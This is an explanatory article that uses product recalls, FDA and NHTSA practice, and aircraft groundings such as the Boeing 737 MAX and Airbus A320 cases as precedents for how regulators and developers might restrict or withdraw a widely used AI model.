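# Product recalls and aircraft groundings as precedents for withdrawing a widely used AI model

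## What recalls, groundings and withdrawals are

Recalls, groundings and withdrawals are ways of dealing with a product that proves dangerous after many people are already using it. Carmakers recall cars, aviation authorities ground aircraft, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to withdraw models, sometimes because a government told them to.

Recalls, groundings and withdrawals all involve the same difficult decision. The defect will hurt some of the people it reaches if the product stays in use, but removing the product harms its dependent users, the people and organisations whose work, health or safety relies on it. Examples are a patient with no other breathing machine and a firm whose software calls a model that has been withdrawn. Collateral disruption is the harm a withdrawal does to dependent users, including harm from whatever they use instead. A regulator or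 manufacturer can also restrict the product or repair it where it is. Many past cases were restrictions or repairs of this kind, often under names that suggest something more drastic.

### A recall need not take the product back

The terms are inconsistent because legislators wrote safety law one product category and one country at a time, and each agency developed its own vocabulary. In *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?*, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) reviewed 510 reports, interviewed 25 practitioners and compared ten sets of recall data to find what the terms have in common. They defined a recall broadly as anything an organisation does, voluntarily or under legal compulsion, to keep people from using consumer goods that are unsafe or break the rules. Canadian food inspectors told them that the trade avoids the word "recall" because it sounds bad, which adds to the confusion.

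Under US law, a recalled product often doesn't go back to the factory, although the word "recall" suggests that it does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that breaks the law seriously enough for the agency to take legal action. A correction means repairing, modifying, adjusting, relabelling, inspecting or even destroying the product without moving it elsewhere. A removal means taking it somewhere else to do any of those things. The difference is where the work is done, and it has little to do with severity. Scrapping a faulty pump in the hospital basement is a correction, while shipping it to the manufacturer's factory for a new label is a removal.

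A recall does not always remove the device from use. FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* explains that surgeons do not always have to take out a recalled implant, such as an artificial hip, and that companies often ask doctors to discuss the risks of removing it and of leaving it in. Even Class I recalls, the most serious grade, where a device has a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death, are often not removals. KFF Health News' *Unpacking the FDA's Non-Recall Recalls* gives the agency's count of 338 Class I recalls from 2019 through 2023. Of these, 174 were removals and 164, nearly half, were corrections, in which the device was not taken away.

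A "market withdrawal" is weaker than a "recall", though it sounds stronger. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* reserves the term for minor violations that would not lead to legal action and for cases with no violation, such as routine stock rotation. That category is unrelated to the withdrawal of an AI model, which means ending or suspending access to a model already in use, whoever makes the decision.

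When a car is recalled, the manufacturer can repair it, replace it or refund the owner, according to *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. The repair may now be an over-the-air update, a software change that the manufacturer sends remotely to a car its owner keeps driving. Whether an update counts as a recall depends on what it fixes, regardless of how it is delivered. Astvansh and colleagues conclude that an update can be a recall if it cures a safety defect or a breach of the rules. NHTSA tells car owners that manufacturers must file a recall for any unreasonable safety risk, whether the fault is mechanical, electrical or in the software.

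### Aircraft have directives instead

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader demanded a recall of the Boeing 737 MAX after its crashes, but neither Boeing nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used that word. The FAA's usual instrument is the airworthiness directive, a legally binding rule that requires operators to inspect an aircraft, change it, or stop flying it. The agency issues one under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* (2002) when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and thinks the same condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. An operator that ignores a directive commits a separate violation with each flight. But anyone may propose another way of reaching an acceptable level of safety, and the FAA can permit an aircraft to fly to a repair facility.

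A grounding is an order that aircraft of a given type may not fly until stated conditions are met. A directive can ground aircraft or require much less. After a Boeing 737 burned on the ground in Japan in August 2007, the FAA issued a directive giving operators 24 days to inspect the wings of similar aircraft, which kept flying in the meantime. In January 2013, after a second battery fire aboard a Boeing 787, it issued a directive that barred US airlines from flying the 787.

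An official at the US consumer product regulator told Astvansh and colleagues that grounding an aircraft isn't called a recall because the word covers goods individuals buy, and companies buy aircraft. That explanation is a bit weak, since hospitals buy heart monitors and the FDA recalls those, and the three researchers list aircraft among the US recall data they examined. The official also said, "By its very nature, a service cannot be recalled," which is more relevant to AI. Most people who use a leading AI model never possess it. They send it requests over the internet, which looks much more like a service than a good, so a law written for recalling goods may not cover it.

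### Voluntary, negotiated and ordered action

A manufacturer can act on its own initiative, under pressure from a regulator, or under an order. Orders are rare in the United States. The FDA classifies even the recalls it requests as voluntary, and it acknowledges in its guidance that companies sometimes recall a product only after the agency raises concerns.

Car recalls show how a regulator can press a manufacturer to act. NHTSA staff decide whether to investigate by weighing the number of complaints and the severity of the outcomes against the number of vehicles on the road, with no fixed number of complaints that triggers an investigation. If they investigate and find a safety defect, they present the case to a panel of experts from across the agency. If the panel agrees, the manufacturer may get a last chance to present new analysis before it receives a Recall Request Letter. The letter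 is only a request, but the agency can follow it with a final decision and an order, and can go to court to enforce the order. The manufacturer can challenge the order in a federal district court, where the agency carries the burden of proof, though the manufacturer may have to notify its customers of the dispute in the meantime.

To force a recall of a medical device, the FDA must first order the firm to stop distributing it immediately and to tell health professionals to stop using it. The agency can issue this order once it has given the firm a chance to consult and has found a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. The firm can ask for a hearing. After that, the FDA may amend the order to require a recall.

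Astvansh and colleagues counted 25,450 recalls under NHTSA's supervision between 1966 and December 2021, and the agency classed 21% of them as "influenced". The FDA classed 0.34% of its recalls from October 2002 to October 2020 as either mandated or influenced. The gap probably reflects differences in labelling more than in behaviour, since a phone call from the FDA may not appear in the data.

The low figures also have two possible explanations. The power to compel a recall may work without being used, because a manufacturer that expects to lose recalls the product itself and keeps some control over timing and wording. Or regulators may be too deferential, as safety advocates have charged. The percentages don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that "voluntary" describes the legal form of a recall and is little guide to who wanted it.

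### How an AI model reaches its users

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls. Some people use it through the developer's own app. Programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send the model requests and receive answers. Large customers often buy access from a cloud reseller, such as Google's Vertex AI platform, which offers Anthropic's Claude models. A great many people use another firm's product with a model built into it, perhaps without knowing which model.

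All these routes end at the same servers, so whoever controls the servers can cut off every user at once, whereas a carmaker cannot take back all its cars at once. Anthropic cut off access in June 2026, when a US government order led it to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers, according to *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026). *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) reported that access was back on 1 July.

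A model's resellers, as well as its developer, can cut off access to it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that operate while a model is running, describes how a platform can slow a customer's access, suspend that customer, or retire a model version on a published timetable. Google has separate terms for consenting to and revoking access to certain Claude models, including Mythos and Fable.

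Finding the users who depend on a model is harder than cutting them off. A carmaker can get owners' names from state motor vehicle offices and write to each owner. A model developer knows its paying customers but may not know who their customers are.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can take down the download page but can't retrieve the copies people already have. A theft or leak of a hosted model's parameters would create the same problem.

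Rollback, a return to an earlier software or model version, may well be a gentler alternative to withdrawal for a model that only answers questions. Agents, which are models that take actions on a user's behalf, are harder to roll back. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested recovery procedure that covers the old configuration, the versions of the tools the agent used and, if the update altered the agent's stored memory, a snapshot of that memory. If the agent has written to outside systems, somebody has to make offsetting entries there, and some effects cannot be undone. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that even after full withdrawal, biased decisions and workflows built around a system can remain.

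### Steps short of shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early attempt to list the options between leaving a hosted model in full service and withdrawing it entirely. It draws on cybersecurity incident response and proposes a toolkit of measures that developers could combine to suit the threat.

| Kind of correction | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups, or keep an approved list and cut off everyone else |
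| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, end users or applications |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter dangerous outputs, shorten the text the model can work with, stop customers from training it further, reduce its autonomy |
| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, offer a narrower version, cut the model off from outside tools |
| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market, power down its servers, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review approves |

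Some of these measures are weaker than they look. For example, training that supposedly removes a dangerous capability may only steer the model away from using it, as the three researchers concede in a footnote.

The approved list is probably the most useful idea, because it deals directly with collateral disruption. In one of two invented scenarios, people use a model's agents to run a destabilisation campaign and steal trade secrets. The developer cuts the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. In the other scenario, attackers are getting past the model's filters faster than the developer can patch them. The developer considers sparing its approved customers, but decides that attackers could hijack their accounts and shuts the model down completely. Safety-critical customers get help first in switching to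 a less capable system or to human operators. An older version of the same model can serve as a fallback only if it lacks the fault. If the developer can't tell whether it does, it may have to withdraw earlier versions too.

O'Brien and two colleagues expected AI models to become harder to shut down over time. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone had built much on either. Shutting down a model that thousands of businesses rely on can break their products and send them to a competitor, and in some industries it could cause deaths. The researchers therefore advised developers to arrange fallbacks in advance and to write the right to impose restrictions into customer contracts. Their proposal was not based on a real incident, and it leaves out open-weight models, for which they considered such restrictions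 largely unenforceable.

### Five questions for every case

Aircraft, breathing machines, cars and AI models differ in most respects, but the same five questions can be put to each.

1. **What evidence triggered action?** It might be deaths, a pattern of complaints, a laboratory test or a single demonstration. The FDA's hazard evaluation asks whether injuries have already happened, and also how likely they are.
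2. **How wide was the action?** A regulator can reach one production lot or a whole type, and a developer can cut off one customer or the world.
3. **How much notice did users get?** An order to cease distribution takes effect immediately. A platform retiring an old model version may give months.
4. **What could users turn to?** The FDA expects a firm planning a recall to consider whether essential products will remain available. For an AI model the substitute might be an older version, a rival's model or a person.
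5. **What allowed a return?** These are the conditions of return: what someone had to show or change before use could resume, and who judged whether they had done it.

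## The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2020

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash and reminded pilots how to handle the fault, then grounded the MAX in the United States for 20 months after the second. Congress later obtained much of the agency's internal reasoning, including a numerical forecast of further crashes, so there is an unusually clear record of how a regulator chose a restriction first and a withdrawal later.

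### How one bad sensor reading could push the nose down

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit in a different position, and they tended to lift the nose further when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. This consistency would save airlines money because pilots who already flew the 737 would need little new training. Dan Carey, who led the pilots' union at American Airlines, made this point in testimony quoted in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

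Boeing engineers described how MCAS worked in slides for an internal safety meeting on 15 November 2018, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) printed the slides in a hearing record. Vanes on the outside of the aircraft measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS read only one vane, connected to the flight control computer that was active on that flight. If the reading passed a threshold while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so the full movement took about nine seconds.

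A pilot could reverse the push with a thumb switch. But five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS pushed again if the reading was still high, and a broken vane could keep giving a high reading for the rest of the flight. Pulling back on the control column normally stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down, but Boeing had bypassed that safeguard for MCAS. If the crew didn't fully undo each push, the pushes added up until the column could no longer hold the nose up. The crew could stop the pushes by flipping the cutout switches beside their seats, which disconnected the stabiliser's motor.

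The crew had to work this out amid other alarms. The same false reading could make the control column shake, as it does before a stall, and trigger a warning that the airspeed readings disagreed. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of the flight crew manual.

### The November directive

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, with 189 people aboard. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that required airlines to revise their flight manuals. The directive warned that a false high reading could produce repeated nose-down commands and leave the crew with "difficulty controlling the airplane", as quoted in a briefing paper from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2019). Crews were to respond with the procedure they already knew for a stabiliser moving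 by itself. The directive did not mention MCAS, as Aerospace America pointed out.

This restriction was weak because it changed pilots' written instructions but not the aircraft. Both the FAA and Boeing regarded it as a stopgap until Boeing rewrote the software, which they expected to happen soon. On 27 November a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the repair would take "maybe six weeks-ish", according to a recording obtained by the House committee.

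Safety therefore depended on pilots reacting correctly and fast, and Boeing had reason to doubt that they would. In 2012 one of its test pilots, facing a false MCAS activation in a simulator, took more than ten seconds to respond, compared with the four seconds assumed in FAA guidance, and called the result catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the test result with the FAA or with airlines. In 2019 the NTSB, the US accident investigator, issued recommendations about these assumptions on pilot response, asking the FAA to make Boeing account for how simultaneous alarms affect a crew.

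### How the FAA calculates risk

With the directive in force, FAA engineers calculated how dangerous the unrepaired aircraft was. They used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), the agency's standard method for faults found in airliners already in service. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains the method.

An engineer first traces a chain of events from the fault to a crash. For the MAX, the chain ran from a vane stuck at a high reading, through repeated pushes by MCAS, to a crew that failed to stop them. The engineer then estimates how many times the fault will occur in the remaining life of the fleet, using its rate of occurrence, the number of aircraft, how much they fly and for how many years. Two more estimates follow: the probability that an occurrence ends in disaster, and the severity of the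 disaster. Multiplying the three gives the risk:

fleet risk = expected occurrences × probability of disaster per occurrence × severity

Severity changes its meaning along the way. When the question is whether a fault needs fixing at all, severity is the fraction of people aboard who would die, so the answer comes out roughly as a number of fatal crashes. When the question is how long the repair may take, severity is a number of deaths. The engineer compares the answers with these guidelines:

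| Measure | Guideline for airliners | Meaning of a result above it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes over the fleet's remaining life if nobody acts | 0.02 | The fault may need mandatory correction |
| Risk to one person if nobody acts | 1 death per 10 million flight hours | The same, for cases where a small fleet hides a high risk |
| Deaths across the fleet while the repair is under way | 3 | The repair is taking too long |
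| Risk to one person while the repair is under way | 1 death per million flight hours | Keep passenger flights to a minimum |
| The same | 1 death per 100,000 flight hours | No passenger flights for any period |

A board of FAA staff then chooses between an emergency directive, a directive that takes effect before the public can comment, a proposed rule that is open to comment first, and no directive. In urgent cases the FAA acts on a quick qualitative judgement and does the full calculation afterwards, as it did with the MAX.

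### The forecast of 3 December 2018

The engineers assumed that the MAX fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in a hundred would fail to handle a false MCAS activation. They forecast about 15.4 fatal crashes with the November directive in force but no change to the software, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. That was 770 times the 0.02 guideline. Their analysis, printed in the record of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives 2,920.9 deaths, or about 190 per crash, which is close to the number aboard the Lion Air flight.

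The forecast depends most on the assumed rate of crew failure. If one crew in a hundred fails, 15.4 crashes imply roughly 1,500 false activations over the life of the fleet. The forecast is proportional to the failure rate, so if one crew in ten failed, the same method would give about 154 crashes. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA had concluded that 99 crews in 100 could follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds. The evidence available in December 2018 didn't support so much confidence. Two Lion Air crews had faced the fault in the same aircraft. The first landed safely with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, but the aircraft crashed the next day with the second crew.

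How alarming the forecast looks also depends on the period it covers. The House committee put that period at 30 years and concluded that the FAA was predicting a fatal crash every two years. The Columbian reported 40 years, and other accounts give as many as 45. Some may have counted the working life of one aircraft, which Boeing put at 30 years, and others the time until airlines retire the last one.

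The figure of "one crash every two years" is misleading because it is for a fleet of 4,800, and only 387 MAXs were flying in March 2019. Over 30 years, 15.4 crashes among 4,800 aircraft is one crash per 9,400 or so aircraft-years of service. At that rate, a fleet of 387 would have a crash about once in 24 years.

This helps to explain how the review board, looking at a forecast of nearly 3,000 deaths, could record that the risk was "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines had the new software. The FAA expected Boeing to have a repair ready by July 2019. As a rough reconstruction, suppose that an average of 400 aircraft flew for those seven months. The forecast then implies a 2 or 3 per cent chance of a crash and, on average, three to five deaths, depending on which period is right. The guideline for a repair period is three deaths.

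By the same calculation, the chance of a crash between the analysis and 10 March was about one in a hundred. It is much more likely that the inputs were wrong, probably the 99 per cent success rate, than that the crash was extraordinary bad luck.

### What the National Academies found wrong

The National Academies reviewed the FAA's method in 2022 and found that it had no way of properly assessing how reliable crews are in the conditions they face. Nuclear regulators and NASA have for years used formal methods to do this, breaking a task into steps, estimating the error rate for each from simulator or operating data, and adjusting for stress, fatigue and training. The FAA's method also had no documented way to handle software faults. It was therefore weakest on the two things the MAX forecast depended on, a piece of software and a pilot's reaction to it.

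The reviewers' other main complaint was that engineers compared a single number with a guideline without giving an uncertainty range, though many of the inputs came from limited data or an engineer's judgement. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". The range for the MAX forecast would have been very wide, and showing it might have changed how the board interpreted the result.

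The method was also poorly maintained. Its guidelines rested on accident data from 2002 to 2006. The National Academies found that the FAA had only one recognised expert left after the engineer who developed the method retired, and made 13 recommendations, including independent review of important analyses. The FAA has since drafted a new edition of its *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, which keeps the same basic multiplication.

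The National Academies reported that engineers have no numerical threshold for deciding whether to ground an aircraft, and that they shouldn't have one. Only the FAA's head, the Administrator, can make that decision, with wide discretion. The rule in the last row of the table, that airliners should not carry passengers above a certain level of risk, is a guideline for engineers. It resembles a threshold for grounding, but it does not bind the Administrator, who can ground an aircraft below that level of risk or let one fly above it.

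Because the numbers are so shaky, there is a good case for letting officials use their discretion. But that works only if the official making the decision sees the numbers, and nobody has shown that this happened. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee that he wasn't familiar with the details of the analysis. The FAA declined to tell the committee who else had known of it at the time.

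### Did the FAA gamble?

The public learned of the forecast a year later, when the House committee released it at a hearing on 11 December 2019 (Roll Call, *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2019). The committee's final report, written by Democratic staff, charged that the FAA and Boeing had gambled with the public's safety. The FAA knew that MCAS was a main cause of the Lion Air crash and had forecast more than 15 further crashes, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing delivered nearly 150 more.

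Steve Dickson, who became FAA Administrator after the grounding, defended the agency. Aerospace America quoted him as saying of the directive, "Immediate aggressive action was being taken." FlightGlobal reported that he told CNBC the FAA ran the analysis to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS.

 

Boeing added that its calculation agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process. Bahrami's defence to the House committee was that pilots are part of the system and that aircraft designers rely on them to do certain things.

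Some of this is right. The forecast described what would happen if nobody ever repaired MCAS, and Boeing was already working on a repair. A regulator that grounded every aircraft with a result above 0.02 would ground aircraft constantly. Dickson's other argument is weaker. He said at the hearing that the FAA hadn't known the root cause of the crash, but then acknowledged in writing that the agency knew after the accident that a faulty vane had triggered MCAS. "Gambled" is a fair word if it means that the FAA accepted a risk on behalf of passengers who knew nothing about it. The worse failure was probably that nobody tested the assumption about crews, even though a few days of simulator sessions with ordinary airline pilots could have tested it.

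### Three days in March

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The next day, China's regulator ordered the country's airlines to stop flying the MAX, citing the similarity between two crashes of new aircraft soon after takeoff. Indonesia followed within hours, and Britain and the European Union did so on 12 March. About 50 regulators had acted before the United States did.

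The FAA, by contrast, at first defended keeping the aircraft in service, though it had already decided to require changes to its software. In its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), dated 11 March, it told foreign regulators that it had no data from which to draw conclusions or take action. It listed what it had done since the Lion Air crash, and said that it expected to require changes by April to how MCAS activated, how it used the vane signals and how far it could move the stabiliser.

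The Transportation Department's inspector general later examined the delay. His office found that the FAA had waited for better data and had not overridden internal recommendations to ground the aircraft, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. The agency received raw flight data on 11 March but struggled to compare it with the more detailed Lion Air data. AVweb also quotes the review as saying that early information about the aircraft's configuration suggested MCAS might not be involved.

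That clears the FAA of ignoring its own staff, but it doesn't settle which regulators were right, because they disagreed mainly about what to do before the facts were known. China and Europe wanted evidence that the MAX was safe before letting it fly again, while the FAA wanted evidence that it was unsafe before grounding it. The FAA's position was arguable after one crash but much harder to defend after two in five months, with a known fault and an unfinished repair. The inspector general also recommended that the FAA document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet, according to HSToday.

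### The order of 13 March

On 12 March FAA engineers completed another risk analysis, and the FAA issued the grounding order the next day. The agency told FlightGlobal that the analysis supported a grounding. The order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), fills two pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

The FAA's grounding order rests on two provisions of federal law. One lets the Administrator issue orders needed to carry out the agency's safety duties, and the other lets an order take effect immediately when the Administrator determines that an emergency exists. Daniel Elwell, the acting Administrator, based that determination on wreckage that showed how the Ethiopian aircraft was configured just after takeoff and on refined satellite tracking of its path. This evidence indicated "some similarities" with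 the Lion Air crash and a possible shared cause. The order never mentions MCAS. Elwell needed only to determine that an emergency existed, so he could act before anyone had established what was wrong. An ordinary airworthiness directive would have required the FAA to find an unsafe condition in the product.

The order covered US airlines wherever they flew and all other operators inside US territory. It did not apply to foreign airlines flying elsewhere, and only 74 of the 387 MAXs in service were on the US register. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again. The FAA could issue special permits to fly aircraft without passengers to storage, repair or maintenance. It could also issue experimental certificates that let Boeing test design changes, which was necessary to show that a repair worked.

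Individuals and small businesses that broke the order faced a civil penalty of up to $13,333 per flight, and pilots faced up to $1,466 or the loss of their licence. The serious threat to an airline was losing its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

The order had no end date. The Administrator would lift or change it after determining that the ban was "no longer necessary to address an emergency". The order did not specify a repair, a test or a deadline. That was reasonable when nobody yet knew the cause, but it left Boeing and the airlines with no idea how long the grounding would last.

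### What the grounding cost

The worldwide grounding idled 387 aircraft at 59 operators and affected about 8,600 flights a week. Airlines cancelled flights, kept older aircraft in service longer and leased replacements. United put larger aircraft on some routes. Because the return date kept slipping, airlines took the MAX out of their schedules a few months at a time. Boeing kept building aircraft it could not deliver, parking some in employee car parks, until it suspended production in January 2020. Its direct costs, including compensation to airlines, reached roughly $20 billion, and it also lost orders.

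The disruption to passengers was modest. The MAX was a small part of the world's fleet. In a 2013 presentation, included in the record printed by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing counted 6,400 aircraft across all 737 models. Airlines replaced the MAX mostly with older 737s and Airbus aircraft that could do the same job and had long safety records, so the grounding made hardly anyone less safe. The pandemic then reduced air travel in 2020, and for the last eight months of the grounding airlines had more aircraft than they could use.

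### The conditions of return

Boeing expected the repair to take six weeks, but it took two years. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that the agency, working with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and review panels, identified seven safety issues. Boeing redesigned the system so that both flight control computers worked at the same time, and repeatedly tested how the new software behaved when something failed. MCAS now compares both vanes and stays off if their readings disagree. It pushes the nose down only once per event, and a pilot can always overcome it with the control column.

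The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, in stages. For MAXs already on the US register, it replaced the order with Airworthiness Directive 2020-24-02, and these aircraft needed the corrections before they flew again. Airlines had to install the new software, reroute some wiring, test the angle-of-attack vanes and make a flight without passengers. Pilots had to complete new training, including time in a simulator, whereas Boeing had proposed reading-only training in January 2019. The FAA also kept the final check on each newly built MAX, which it had previously delegated to Boeing.

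The JATR (2019), a panel of experts from several countries' regulators, had urged designers to remove hazards through design and minimise reliance on pilots. The final repair largely followed this advice. However, investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. Those tests were supposed to check the assumption that had failed in 2018.

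### Why other regulators did their own reviews

Countries normally rely heavily on the regulator of the country where an aircraft is designed. The MAX damaged that arrangement because the FAA had certified the aircraft, kept it flying after the first crash and defended it after the second. According to the House committee, FAA staff had also reviewed MCAS in early 2019 and found no breach of the rules. US approval of the repair was therefore not enough for foreign regulators, since an aircraft could comply with US rules and still be this dangerous.

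The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set its own conditions for the 737 MAX's return to service. It would approve Boeing's design changes itself, review the design more broadly, and wait until investigators understood both crashes well enough and crews had adequate training. The reviews partly overlapped, since European and Canadian regulators joined the FAA in evaluating pilot training. Canada and EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. Unlike the FAA, both let pilots pull a circuit breaker to silence a falsely triggered stick shaker, which warns of a stall. EASA also temporarily barred certain high-precision landing approaches. The extra work led to only small differences, but it gave foreign passengers and airlines an approval that did not depend on the FAA's judgment.

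The FAA similarly said that it would restrict a foreign MAX's access to US airspace if the aircraft's home regulator did not require the new design or something equally safe. China, the first country to ground the aircraft, approved the changes in December 2021, and its airlines resumed passenger flights with the MAX in January 2023.

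## Short groundings: the 737 MAX 9 in 2024 and the Airbus A320 in 2025

The 2019 order kept the 737 MAX out of service for 20 months, largely because Boeing had no working repair when the grounding began. Two later groundings were far shorter. The 737 MAX 9 grounding in 2024 ended after 20 days, and the Airbus A320 grounding in 2025 was over for most aircraft within a weekend. In both cases, regulators knew which part was at fault and which aircraft had it, and airline mechanics could fix it themselves. Both groundings were short even though nobody had yet established why the part had failed.

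### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at nearly 15,000 feet, minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that serves as an emergency exit on planes with more seats. All 177 people aboard survived, partly because nobody was sitting next to the panel.

Alaska stopped flying its 65 MAX 9s that night. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that grounded about 171 aircraft, most of which belonged to Alaska and United. The directive covered only MAX 9s with a plug. MAX 9s with a working door in the same place kept flying, and so did the far more numerous MAX 8, which has no plug.

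The directive barred each aircraft from flying until mechanics had inspected it and corrected any faults by a method the FAA approved. At first the FAA expected an inspection to take four to eight hours, which suggested a grounding of a few days. But Boeing was already revising its inspection instructions on 9 January, a day after issuing them. Alaska and United had meanwhile found loose hardware on other aircraft. On 12 January the FAA announced that it wanted results from 40 aircraft before it would approve a final procedure.

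The FAA approved an inspection process on 24 January. Mechanics had to check the bolts, guide tracks and fittings, examine both door plugs and dozens of related parts, retighten fasteners and repair any damage. Alaska Airlines estimated that this would take up to 12 hours per aircraft. It resumed passenger flights on the MAX 9 on 26 January, and United followed a day later. Alaska had been cancelling 110 to 150 flights a day, and it estimated that the grounding cost it about $150 million, which Boeing later covered.

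The NTSB published its preliminary findings on 6 February, after the aircraft had returned to service. Four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upward were missing. Boeing's factory workers had opened the plug to reach damaged rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back. The FAA could reasonably let the aircraft fly before it had this explanation, because the inspection would find missing bolts regardless of why they were missing. There was also good evidence that the design was sound, since an older model, the 737-900ER, had flown 11 million hours with the same plug. But inspecting finished aircraft couldn't fix problems in the factory, and on the day it approved the inspection procedure, the FAA also barred Boeing from expanding MAX production.

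### The JetBlue incident

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), states that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. The French accident investigator BEA's notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, states that the autopilot corrected the pitch-down after four or five seconds. The pitch-down probably happened as one flight control computer took over from another.

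These computers are called elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, and each aircraft has two. They move the elevators, which tilt the nose up and down, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. A recent version of their software, L104, came under suspicion.

Airbus tested possible causes in a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydraulics, and ruled out all but radiation, according to *Single Event Upset*, an account from SIDC, Belgium's space weather centre. A high-energy particle can hit a chip and flip a single bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Airbus publicly blamed intense solar radiation, but SIDC thinks a cosmic ray is more likely because no burst of solar particles was in progress on the day of the incident.

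*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how software might make a chip more vulnerable to radiation. Airliners don't carry radiation-hardened chips, which are larger and slower and use more power, so designers assume that bits will flip and try to catch the errors. Several channels can do the same calculation and outvote the one that went wrong. Software can also keep three copies of each critical value and restore a corrupted copy from the other two, as Daniels and his colleagues did for the landing gear of the Airbus A380. Daniels, an experienced engineer, guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked this kind of protection. As of May 2026, the NTSB was still investigating and Airbus had released no more information.

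### One day to change 6,000 aircraft

On 28 November, the day after Thanksgiving in the United States, Airbus (2025) asked airlines to take immediate precautionary action and said passengers should expect disruption. Its technical instruction to airlines, *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), told them to go back to the previous software, L103+, before the next flight. It warned that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure.

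Regulators made the instruction compulsory the same day. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) took effect at 23:59 UTC on 29 November, which gave airlines a little over a day. After that, an affected aircraft could fly only to reach a place where mechanics could do the work, without passengers and in no more than three flights. The FAA's version applied to each US owner from the day they received it.

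The FAA left the MAX in service after the Lion Air crash in 2018, but after a 100-foot drop that killed nobody, European and US regulators grounded every affected A320 until it had different software. Regulators may have become more cautious since the MAX crashes, but the low cost of the repair probably explains more of the difference. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of work per aircraft, or $255, and $140,250 for all the affected US aircraft, excluding parts and cancelled flights. Even so, the repair is cheap enough that a very small chance of an airliner breaking up justifies it.

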